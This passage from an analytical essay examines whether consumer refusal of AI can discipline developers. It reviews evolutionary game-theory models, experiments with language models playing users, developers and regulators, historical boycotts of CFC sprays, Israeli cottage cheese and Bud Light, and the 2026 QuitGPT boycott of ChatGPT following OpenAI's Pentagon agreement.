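Alalawi and colleagues then let users look at the regulator's record and adopt AI only if that record is good, which they call conditional trust. A regulator that neglects enforcement now loses the payoff of 4 it would have received from adoption, far more than the 0.5 it saves. It therefore keeps enforcing even when there are no violations left to catch, and the cycle stops at its second step.

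The equations give these shares, with enforcement costing 0.5:

| Version | Users adopting | Developers complying | Regulators enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward, unsafe AI slightly useful | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| No reward, unsafe AI harmful | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for catches, blind trust | 100% | 67% on average | 33% on average |
| Conditional trust | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row nobody actually refuses. The threat is enough, as long as regulators believe it.

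This is the basis for the claim that conditional refusal supports enforcement. Refusal doesn't replace enforcement, because users in this version judge the regulator and not the developer. A careful developer under a lax regulator therefore loses its customers just as careless developers do. Developers still comply because of the fine, and without it they would save 0.5 by ignoring the rules.

People who refuse AI under all conditions weaken developers' incentive to comply with the rules and regulators' incentive to enforce them. A developer that sells nothing pays no fine, so even if every regulator enforces the rules, complying is the better choice only when more than a third of users are willing to adopt AI. Regulators gain nothing by enforcing the rules for people who would refuse anyway.

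Conditional trust also fails when enforcement costs a regulator more than it can earn from users' trust, such as when enforcement costs 5 and trust earns it at most 4. Alalawi and colleagues found that conditional trust then reduced adoption of AI that would have been slightly useful even when unsafe, because users were waiting for enforcement that regulators had no incentive to provide.

### When users can see what developers do

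*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds the media as a fourth group, from which users learn about regulators and developers. Media commentators can pay to investigate or just guess, and users either follow their advice or never adopt AI.

Enforcement remains necessary, as in the earlier result, if commentators investigate regulators, but not if they investigate developers. When they investigate developers, an unsafe developer sells nothing to users who follow the media, so it loses 4 to save 0.5. Even without a fine, a developer does better by complying once more than one user in eight follows reliable reports. Regulators stop enforcing because they have nothing to gain from it. In this case refusal replaces regulation, which is the clearest departure from the original model.

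The arrangement depends on someone paying for the investigations. If a guess is wrong half the time and all users follow the media, a commentator gains from investigating only if it costs less than half the reputational stakes, meaning the reputation gained by being right plus the reputation lost by being wrong. An investigation costing 0.5 needs stakes above 1, and one costing 5 needs stakes above 10.

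The results are less reassuring without a regulator. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) let users always adopt, never adopt, follow a free outlet that guesses, or pay for one that is right 90% of the time. If everyone used the paid outlet, a safe developer would sell nine times in ten and an unsafe one once in ten. At 0.4 per sale, safety would be more profitable if it cost less than 0.32. But not everyone pays, and cooperation broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25 or the paid outlet cost users more than about 0.35.

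The cycle returns in this version because users can adopt blindly. When most products are safe, paying for information seems wasteful, so users adopt without it. Unsafe developers then exploit them until good information is worth buying again. Alalawi and colleagues' conditional version has no such cycle, partly because its users can only adopt conditionally or refuse.

The starting point also matters. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran their equations from 1,172,286 different starting states, and 38.6% ended with only unsafe AI and no users. The average cooperation rate, which combines users' adoption and developers' safety, was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one setting, the system kept cycling if half the developers were safe at the start but collapsed if only 45% were. Simulated groups of 100 users and 50 developers, however, escaped the collapsed state because their members occasionally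 tried another strategy at random.

### How much checking is enough

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, study people who use the same AI repeatedly. They define trust as checking less often. Some users check in every round and stop adopting when they find a product unsafe. Others check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds. The regulator is no longer a player, and unsafe developers face a fixed penalty.

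Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, a sale is worth 4, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe product is only 0.1. A developer whose customer always adopts earns 3.9 a round from an unsafe product and 3.5 from a safe one. If the customer checks, the unsafe developer makes one sale and then none, for an average of 0.39 a round. Safety becomes the better choice for developers when only about 11% of users check and the rest always adopt.

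That is encouraging for refusers, since a small minority can protect everyone. But the majority are free riding on the minority's checks, and each checker would save money by stopping. When checks cost little, developers in the model settled on safe products despite the small penalty. When a check cost 0.5, user checking and product safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and users eventually gave up the technology.

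Bashir and colleagues conclude that penalties must exceed the cost of safety and that users must be able to check at least occasionally. But in their equations, safe development is stable once the penalty exceeds 0.5, even if every user adopts without checking. The model applies this penalty automatically, whereas Alalawi and colleagues found that regulators stop imposing fines when violations become rare. The result therefore depends on a regulator that keeps enforcing the rules without any pressure from users.

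### Language models in the roles

Some of the same researchers have had language models play the game. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the roles of user, developer and regulator to three copies of either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large. The copies could not communicate. Each read a list of payoffs from the original game and chose between two options, either once or over ten rounds.

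In single-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects on GPT-4o and Mistral Large. GPT-4o's users mostly refused AI without conditional trust, but adding it made trust, compliance and enforcement more common, even when enforcement cost 5. Mistral Large tended towards trust and compliance without conditional trust, but when it was added, users refused AI, developers ignored the rules and regulators did not enforce them. This happened even when enforcement cost only 0.5, a setting in which the original model predicts full cooperation.

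Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while the users it played kept a low level of trust. Cooperation among the Mistral players dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave individual players a personality, such as a strict regulator or a user who avoids risk. Under conditional trust and cheap enforcement, most of these games ended with users refusing AI, developers making unsafe products and regulators not enforcing the rules.

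Balabanova and colleagues ran single-round games with the same two models and a fourth player representing the media. Developers mostly acted safely when the media investigated them, as the equations predict. When the media investigated regulators instead, developers acted unsafely more often than predicted.

These experiments are not good evidence about people. If swapping one language model for another reverses the effect of conditional trust, the experiments can't show whether conditional trust works. They do suggest that the original result is sensitive to how players interpret the payoffs, which is taken as given in the equations.

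### What the result depends on

Conditional refusal works only if users can tell an enforcing regulator from a lax one. If they judge correctly with probability *q*, they trust an enforcing regulator with probability *q* and a lax one with probability 1 − *q*. A regulator then does better by enforcing when 4(2*q* − 1) exceeds the cost of enforcement. Users need to be right just over 56% of the time if that cost is 0.5, and more than 87.5% of the time if it is 3. Alalawi and colleagues expect the cost to be high for frontier models, because evaluating them takes scarce experts and a lot of computing. They recommend a public register of models, so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system.

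The regulator's funding matters just as much. Users can put pressure on the regulator only because it earns less when they refuse to use AI. That may be true of a private auditor that depends on its reputation, but a public agency with a fixed budget loses no funding when people cancel their subscriptions. It would have the same incentives as the regulator in the blind-trust version, unless voters or politicians punished it in some other way.

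Refusing must also harm a user less than accepting an unsafe product would. In these models, a user who refuses loses only the benefit of AI. If going without AI harmed her by 0.5, perhaps because her employer expected her to use it, she would accept an unsafe product that harmed her by 0.4, and her threat to refuse would not be credible.

In addition, the models include only harm to the person who uses the product, so refusing a harmful product is in that person's own interest. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out harm to society. Where AI mainly endangers other people, refusing it is a sacrifice, and the free-riding problem is much worse than these results imply.

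The developers in this model are not really racing. Each earns the same from a sale whatever its rivals do, and there is no prize for finishing first. Complying costs 0.5 and the fine is 1.5, so if cutting corners to go faster brought a further advantage worth more than 1, the fine would no longer deter developers from doing it, even with perfect enforcement. Developers also can't move to a country with a weaker regulator. Alalawi and colleagues list both omissions and suggest modelling rival jurisdictions as loosely connected islands. Developers could then move between islands, and regulators could copy one another. A later review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), still lists as an open question when users' decisions to adopt AI slow a risky race and when they speed it up.

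## What earlier consumer boycotts changed

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman cites past boycotts in support of the QuitGPT campaign. Researchers have measured how several boycotts outside AI affected sales and the companies involved. Three of them have unusually good figures: American shoppers' rejection of certain aerosol sprays in the 1970s, an Israeli boycott of cottage cheese in 2011, and the boycott of Bud Light beer in 2023.

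### Aerosol sprays before the ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, in foams and, most of all, as the propellant in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer. The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs, and one company, DuPont, owned more than half of American production capacity.

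Shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein (2007) in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In June 1975 the household-products company SC Johnson announced that it had removed CFC propellants from its production lines, although its chief executive said only that the ozone hypothesis might be right. Other large manufacturers followed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, estimate that these decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. DuPont's customers acted without waiting for the two or three more years of research that the company had been asking politicians to allow.

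The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported a smaller drop in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Spray cans released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41%. Sunstein's figure is for sprays and the EPA's is for the CFCs in them, which makes the gap harder to explain. Some manufacturers switched propellants and kept selling sprays, so CFC releases should have fallen further than spray sales. The EPA's figure is probably safer to use.

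Buyers can't be credited with all of the 41%, either. Oregon banned CFC sprays, New York required labels on them, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out in October 1976, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. A manufacturer that switched in 1977 may have been preparing for the law as much as responding to its customers.

The federal ban took effect in stages from October 1978, with exemptions for uses such as inhaled medicines and aircraft maintenance. Sunstein reports that production fell by nearly 95%. That would have left about 15 to 26 million pounds a year, depending on whether the fall is measured from the 1977 or the 1973 level. The ban therefore cut annual production by roughly 280 million pounds, compared with a drop of 211 million over the four years before it. It also applied to manufacturers whose customers had never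 complained.

Sprays were easy to give up because other propellant gases and mechanical pumps were already on sale, and the EPA said consumers might not notice the difference. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and two other agencies announced their plans for a ban in 1977, the EPA expected it to cost the aerosol industry up to $267 million a year for four years but to save consumers money.

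### What took a treaty

European governments rejected the American approach, and European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the ban. European producers probably gained share because the American market had shrunk, not because they made up the sales lost there. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers sold mainly to customers near their plants.

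The bigger problem was that other uses of CFCs grew. By the mid-1980s, refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the earlier decline in sprays, and DuPont's scientists expected CFC use to keep growing by several percent a year. The decline in sprays did not directly create demand for these other uses, but it left American producers with spare capacity. This kept CFC prices flat in real terms for over a decade, and the low prices may well have helped the other uses expand.

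Shoppers had little influence over these uses. Someone who disliked CFC sprays could buy a pump, but there was no comparable alternative to the refrigerant in a fridge. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were either too toxic or too expensive. Customers would not pay more while CFCs were available, so the company stopped funding the research.

Success with sprays also reduced the pressure for further action. In 1980 the EPA announced that it intended to freeze CFC production, but Maxwell and Briscoe write that public interest had waned once sprays no longer contained CFCs. Scientists then lowered their estimates of the damage, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in regulating. The plan made no progress until 1985, when British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

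DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs in 1986. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, so a company that switched alone would have lost its customers to those that didn't. Developers face the same problem in the payoff table, and for DuPont a common rule solved it. The rule also suited DuPont because it earned little from CFCs and expected to beat its rivals at making the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between companies and environmentalists coalitions of "the green and the greedy". DuPont helped shape a rule for its own advantage, as happens in regulatory capture, but the public gained as well.

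Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the United States and 22 other countries agreed to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). Governments later tightened this into a phase-out. American production had fallen by 62% by 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*. The protocol has ended 99% of the world's production of the chemicals it controls (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, 2018), a far larger cut than any boycott or national spray ban had achieved.

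The boycott probably did make the treaty easier to reach. Falling spray sales had made CFCs less profitable, so DuPont had less to defend, and Sunstein argues that the early American restrictions gave companies a reason to look for substitutes. But acting early also had a disadvantage. The protocol required equal percentage cuts from 1986 levels, and by then the United States had already given up most CFC sprays. European countries could still meet part of their target by taking that easy step. *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, published by Resources, gives this as a reason why their costs may have been lower. Anyone who cuts back before an agreement therefore has an interest in the date from which it measures cuts.

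Sunstein adds a reason for caution about using the Montreal Protocol as a model. The American government, at least, did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Its officials expected ozone loss to cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and the benefits of preventing them were so large that the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country had.

### Cottage cheese in Israel

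The Israeli boycott had a much smaller aim, which was to lower the price of cottage cheese, a staple in Israel. The price had risen by 43%, to about 7 shekels a tub, since the government stopped controlling it in 2006. On 14 June 2011 a call went out on a Facebook page to stop buying cottage cheese until it cost 5 shekels. Nearly 30,000 people joined within a day, and more than 105,000 had joined by the end of the month.

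In *Consumers' activism*, Hendel, Lach and Spiegel (2017) tracked the boycott using daily sales records from 1,127 shops between January 2010 and April 2012. The average price fell by 24% in two days and was still at about the new level six years later. The number of tubs sold hardly changed at first, because the lower price increased sales while the boycott reduced them. To separate the two effects, Hendel and colleagues used sales from before the boycott to work out how much cheese people would normally have bought at the new price. They estimated that sales at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. The gap closed in around six weeks.

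Boycotters had few alternatives. Three dairies made all the cottage cheese, and the organisers soon extended the boycott to white cheese, the closest substitute. High tariffs kept imports out, so the dairies had no foreign competitor that could take their customers. Supermarkets cut prices first, perhaps to attract shoppers. Tnuva, the largest dairy, refused to lower its prices until new Facebook groups called for a boycott of all its products. It then cut its wholesale price, and the other two dairies followed.

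The boycott reduced sales for only six weeks, which can't explain why prices stayed lower for six years. It also made shoppers more willing to compare brands. Before the boycott, a 1% price rise by one brand increased a competitor's sales by about 0.2% on average, and afterwards by about 1%. But Hendel and colleagues calculate that the changes in demand justified price cuts of only 8% and 5% for two of the brands and none for the third. They think the companies also feared lawsuits and a return of price controls.

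Those fears were reasonable. Within two weeks the government had appointed a committee on food prices, and in September the antitrust authority raided Tnuva's offices. From 2014 the government again controlled the price of white cheese but not of cottage cheese, because it no longer considered the profits on cottage cheese unreasonable. The boycott lowered the price of cottage cheese at once, and the threat of regulation that would bind all three dairies helped to keep it low.

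### Bud Light

Bud Light is the clearest supplier boycott of the three, because people who refused it could buy another light beer from the same shelf. Conservatives began the boycott in April 2023, after the brand worked with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney on a social media post. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales fell by 28% over the next three months, and by more in Republican counties than in Democratic ones. *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (MPR News, 2023) reported a jump in sales of two rivals, Coors Light and Miller Lite.

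The Bud Light boycott was unusually persistent. Liaukonyte told WPSU (2023) that in earlier cases she had studied, the public reaction rose and disappeared within two or three weeks. One was Goya, a food company whose chief executive praised Donald Trump in 2020. Trump's supporters responded by buying more, and sales in heavily Republican counties rose by 56% within two weeks, according to Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023). Bud Light had no such support. Liberals were angry too, because they thought the company had failed to stand by Mulvaney.

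Liaukonyte and colleagues also followed regular Bud Light drinkers through purchase records from a panel of households. In Harvard Business Review, they report that the decline in Democratic counties grew over time, probably because retailers and distributors gave the beer less shelf space. Some customers who had never joined the boycott would then have bought less because they saw less of it.

Mittal (2023), a marketing professor at Rice University, argues that the real cause of the drop in sales was years of mediocre beer and poor management, not the boycott. Those problems may explain why drinkers left so readily, but not why sales dropped so suddenly or why they dropped most in Republican counties.

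The campaign did great damage, and two marketing executives went on leave within weeks, but there was little for boycotters to win. The post had already appeared and the company had no obvious way to undo it, so boycotters had no equivalent of the 5-shekel price at which they could declare victory and start buying again.

### Why people join

A single shopper's purchases are too small to make a visible difference to any of these companies. John and Klein (2003), in *The Boycott Puzzle*, call this the small-agent problem. Unlike free riding, it affects even people who would willingly do their share.

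Cottage cheese can illustrate the difference, with some invented numbers. Suppose that 100,000 households each buy two tubs a week, and that the dairies will cut the price by 1.5 shekels a tub once enough households stop buying. Nobody knows how many that is, and every number from 1 to 100,000 is equally likely. Each household that joins the boycott then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the price cut. The cut would save a household 156 shekels a year, so its own expected gain from joining is less than 0.002 shekels. Going without cheese for a week is a bigger loss than that. But the 100,000 households would together save 15.6 million shekels, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of achieving that is worth 156 shekels. Joining therefore makes sense for someone who cares about other people's savings, but hardly ever otherwise.

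This arithmetic assumes that a boycott of achievable size would make the company give way. If the company would not give way even to all 100,000, the chance is zero and so is the expected gain.

People also boycott for reasons that don't depend on winning, and John and Klein include several motives in an economic model of the decision. *Why we Boycott* (Klein, Smith and John, 2004) tested such motives during a boycott of a multinational that had closed factories. People who found the closures outrageous were more likely to take part, but only a minority of them did. People who wanted to make a difference were also more likely to join, as were those who expected to feel better about themselves for doing so. Those who would have missed the products were less likely to join.

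Seeing others join also helps, as the threshold models suggest. Hendel and colleagues point out that Facebook displayed the number of supporters, which reassured people that they would not be the only ones giving up cheese. The boycott was stronger in areas where more households had computers and internet access. People in those areas were also better educated, so the pattern can't prove that social media was the cause.

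### Reputation and revenue

Bud Light's losses were exceptional. Brayden King, who studies protest against companies at Northwestern University, says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that a typical boycott has little effect on sales revenue. Still, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In 2001, for example, Toyota faced a boycott over an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson considered racist. The company withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses.

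King's explanation is that companies worry about their reputation. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies conceded more often when a boycott received a lot of press attention, and the effect was stronger if their reputation had recently declined. Across 133 boycotts of 177 companies, share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School of Management.

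These results probably make boycotts in general look more effective than they are, because King's sample leaves out every campaign that the national papers ignored. Newspapers may also give more space to campaigns that already look likely to win, so coverage may partly reflect a campaign's strength rather than create it. Even so, the finding matters for the earlier estimate that millions of subscribers would have to leave OpenAI to cancel a $1 billion gain from haste, because that estimate counted only their subscriptions. If bad publicity frightens investors, recruits or regulators, far fewer might be enough to win a concession. King also found that companies with spare resources were better protected against a fall in their share price, which is less encouraging for anyone boycotting a company as well funded as OpenAI.

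### Conditions for success

Three boycotts that happen to have good data are a thin basis for general rules, but they suggest four conditions that helped.

These boycotts targeted specific products that shoppers could recognise, such as a spray can or a tub of cheese, so people knew exactly what to avoid. The narrow targets also limited what the boycotts could achieve, since a campaign against spray cans did nothing about air conditioners.

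Buyers could easily find a substitute. In Liaukonyte's study of Goya, the boycott hurt sales of the company's beans more than sales of its adobo seasoning, because other brands also sell beans and adobo has fewer close substitutes. Cottage cheese is a partial exception. Its buyers had to give up the nearest alternative too, but they could do without cottage cheese for a few weeks.

Customers could see whether a company had complied, because the price of cheese was on the shelf and New York's labels showed which sprays contained CFCs. Customers would find it much harder to check an AI company's promise to test its models more carefully, and governments would have the same difficulty verifying an agreement on AI.

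Finally, each company could do what the boycotters asked and stay in business. Spray manufacturers changed a propellant, and dairies accepted a smaller profit. In 2011 Bank of America dropped a planned $5 monthly fee on debit cards about a month after customers began a boycott. An AI company that gave up a particular contract would be making a similar concession, but stopping AI development altogether would be a far larger concession than any of these.

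None of the three targets was part of a contest between states. The British government resisted limits on CFCs partly because exports of them earned foreign currency, but a market for substitutes could satisfy that commercial interest. No country expected to become weaker than an enemy because its citizens used pump sprays. No government had a military reason to rescue a brewer or a dairy, whereas one might have such a reason to rescue an AI company.

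## The 2026 QuitGPT campaign

QuitGPT is a boycott of ChatGPT, not of chatbots in general. It began in early 2026, after news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes a second grievance, that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was screening résumés with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model.

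The organisers described themselves as democracy activists, and their stated aim was not to slow AI. On its website, QuitGPT argued that OpenAI was fragile because it was losing money and market share, and that making an example of the company would warn other chief executives against siding with Trump. QuitGPT recommended open-source models to people who really needed a chatbot, but added that even Claude or Google's Gemini would be better than ChatGPT.

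### How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic

In late February, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought the campaign a much larger audience. Anthropic already supplied Claude to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Claude ran on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

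In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objected to mass surveillance because the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He considered current AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but he did not reject them on principle and wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence.

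Pentagon officials had threatened to drop Anthropic, to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, and to designate it a "supply chain risk". According to Amodei, the government had never applied that label to an American company. He still refused the Pentagon's demands on 26 February, and offered to help it move to another provider. The administration then applied the label, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, as KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported.

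This is a clear case of replacement, because Anthropic refused and OpenAI took the work. Even if OpenAI had refused too, the Pentagon would have had another supplier. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to deploy its chatbot, Grok, on classified systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. A senior US official, Jeremy Lewin, said OpenAI and xAI had both accepted a compromise that Anthropic had turned down.

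OpenAI denied that it had settled for weaker protection. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it ruled out the same two uses as Anthropic and added a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Yet the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to fill the gap. Its models run only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, it keeps control of its safety filters, and its staff monitor the work. It also said that the contract refers to the laws as they stood in February 2026, so a later change in the law would not loosen it. However, the original wording on surveillance mostly referred to existing law, which Amodei considered inadequate.

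Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI out of the Pentagon's classified systems, and the Pentagon penalised the company for it. A federal judge in California suspended the penalties in March and later found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. But in September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that this ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. In the earlier payoff table, a careful developer loses out because its rival gets ahead, but here the customer punished the careful developer as well.

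A common rule would probably have changed the result, even if it had bound only the government and not developers. If Congress had barred the government from using purchased data for mass surveillance, the Pentagon could not have escaped the ban by changing suppliers. By late March, senators from both parties wanted to address military AI in the annual defence bill, according to Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*. OpenAI had meanwhile asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms it had accepted. That would have treated the companies equally, but with no more protection than OpenAI's terms provided.

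### Counting the people who left

In February TechRadar reported that more than 17,000 people had signed pledges saying they had cancelled or would cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The campaign claimed a total of 700,000 by the middle of the month, according to Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT*, and 2.5 million in early March. By June its figure was four million, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

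These totals include more than cancelled subscriptions. KTVU explains that the 2.5 million people had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of their boycott on social media. Only one of the several boxes on the sign-up form was for people who had cancelled a paid plan. TechRounder traced the figure to a banner on the campaign's website, where the organisers called it an estimate from signatures, social media shares and app data. The estimate may count some people more than once and may include others who never used ChatGPT.

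The best-known statistic about the boycott, a 295% jump in uninstalls, comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks mobile app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published by the firm, reports that nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI reached its agreement, as on Friday. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls ran at about three times their average for the previous month.

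Neither figure is a share of ChatGPT's users. If one user in 10,000 deleted the app on an ordinary day, a 295% increase would raise that to about four in 10,000. People who delete the app can still use ChatGPT in a browser, and deleting it does not by itself cancel a subscription.

Lee's other figures show more clearly how behaviour changed. Each entry in this table is a day-over-day change in the United States.

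| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Part of ChatGPT's drop in daily users was probably the usual weekend lull, because the number of users was only 2% lower than the previous week. US visits to its website fell more, by 17% from the previous week. Worldwide, the number of people using the app rose by 3% on Monday 2 March.

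Claude gained much more than ChatGPT lost in percentage terms. It had risen from 124th in Apple's US App Store in late January to first, and on 2 March it overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. Claude's worldwide daily users grew by 10% that day. If all the extra users had come from ChatGPT, it would have lost less than 0.2% of its audience.

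### What the boycott could cost OpenAI

*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026), published in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, estimated the financial damage from a deliberately high number of departures. If 10 million people left and 5% of them were paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, worth $120 million a year. That is 0.4% of the company's target of about $30 billion for 2026. Alberto printed 0.33%, but the mistake doesn't affect his conclusion that the loss would be a rounding error.

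His assumption about who pays matters more. People who care enough to join a boycott may be heavier users than average, and so more likely to subscribe. If all four million people in the campaign's June total had cancelled a $20-a-month plan for a year, OpenAI would have lost $960 million, or 3.2% of the target. The true figure must be much lower, since the total includes people who only shared a post. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, so it now also loses some income when free users leave, although it saves the cost of serving them.

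However, a boycott could make OpenAI give up a contract without threatening the whole company, as long as it cost OpenAI more than the contract was worth. In June 2025 OpenAI won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). It would lose about that much revenue if 833,000 Plus subscribers left for a year. But the 2026 agreement may be worth more, and OpenAI had just seen how the government treated a company that refused. Avoiding the same treatment was probably worth far more to OpenAI than the contract.

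Alberto's second approach used a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues on how groups change their conventions. Groups of 20 people settled on a shared norm, and then a few participants who were secretly working with the researchers pushed for a new one. They succeeded only once they made up 25% of a group. A quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 225 million people. Alberto admits that the experiment was about social norms in small groups, not consumer products. That is a large difference, because the participants were playing a coordination game, in which people do better by doing what others do, whereas Claude works just as well for someone whose friends all use ChatGPT.

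### ChatGPT's users and revenue by late 2026

ChatGPT was much bigger by the end of the year than when the boycott began. In March it had roughly 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, by Alberto's figures. In November OpenAI told investors that it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

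Growth had been slower earlier in the year. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes the third quarter as a rebound and attributes it to newer models and business products. The boycott may have contributed to the slower growth, but there are other explanations. ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had already fallen from 69% to 45% between January 2025 and January 2026, before the campaign could have had much effect. Anthropic was also winning business customers with its coding tool.

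OpenAI's annualized revenue stopped growing in October and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). By then the Pentagon dispute was more than seven months old, so the boycott is unlikely to have been the main cause.

The boycott may still have slowed OpenAI's growth. The Bud Light researchers compared Republican with Democratic counties, and a similar comparison of ChatGPT subscriptions would be a better test than the company's total revenue. Any revenue lost to the boycott was too small to stop OpenAI from growing quickly.

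### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI revised the agreement within days. On 2 March it published additional wording that prohibits the intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI's chief executive called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*) and said he should not have rushed to announce it (FOX 10 Phoenix, *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*).

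The new wording covers the purchased data that Amodei had written about on 26 February. The Pentagon therefore replaced Anthropic with OpenAI on slightly different terms from those it first agreed. The revision did not change the clause on autonomous weapons, and the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument about unplanned surveillance. SiliconANGLE reported on 3 March that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the revised agreement.

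The revision can't be credited to customers alone, because Anthropic's public argument, the bad press and the cancellations all came in the same few days, and the timing alone doesn't show which of them influenced OpenAI. OpenAI says the Pentagon had never intended to use the technology for domestic surveillance. If so, neither side gave up anything it wanted. QuitGPT's protest outside OpenAI's headquarters was the day after the new wording appeared. The speed of the change suggests that OpenAI was worried about its reputation, since it could hardly have known by then how much revenue it would lose. This fits Brayden King's finding that companies give way to boycotts mainly to protect their image.

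The campaign's original complaint had less effect. In late March, a political fund backed by the Brockmans was still financing other groups. Transformer reports that one of these had spent $3.7 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. That month OpenAI also closed its video app Sora and shelved plans for erotic content in ChatGPT, and its charitable foundation pledged $1 billion in grants for the year. Transformer interpreted these changes partly as an effort to win back public opinion from Anthropic. But OpenAI had already committed the grant money to good causes, and closing Sora was also part of a plan to focus on business customers. None of these changes committed the company to building new models more slowly.

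### A narrow target and imperfect alternatives

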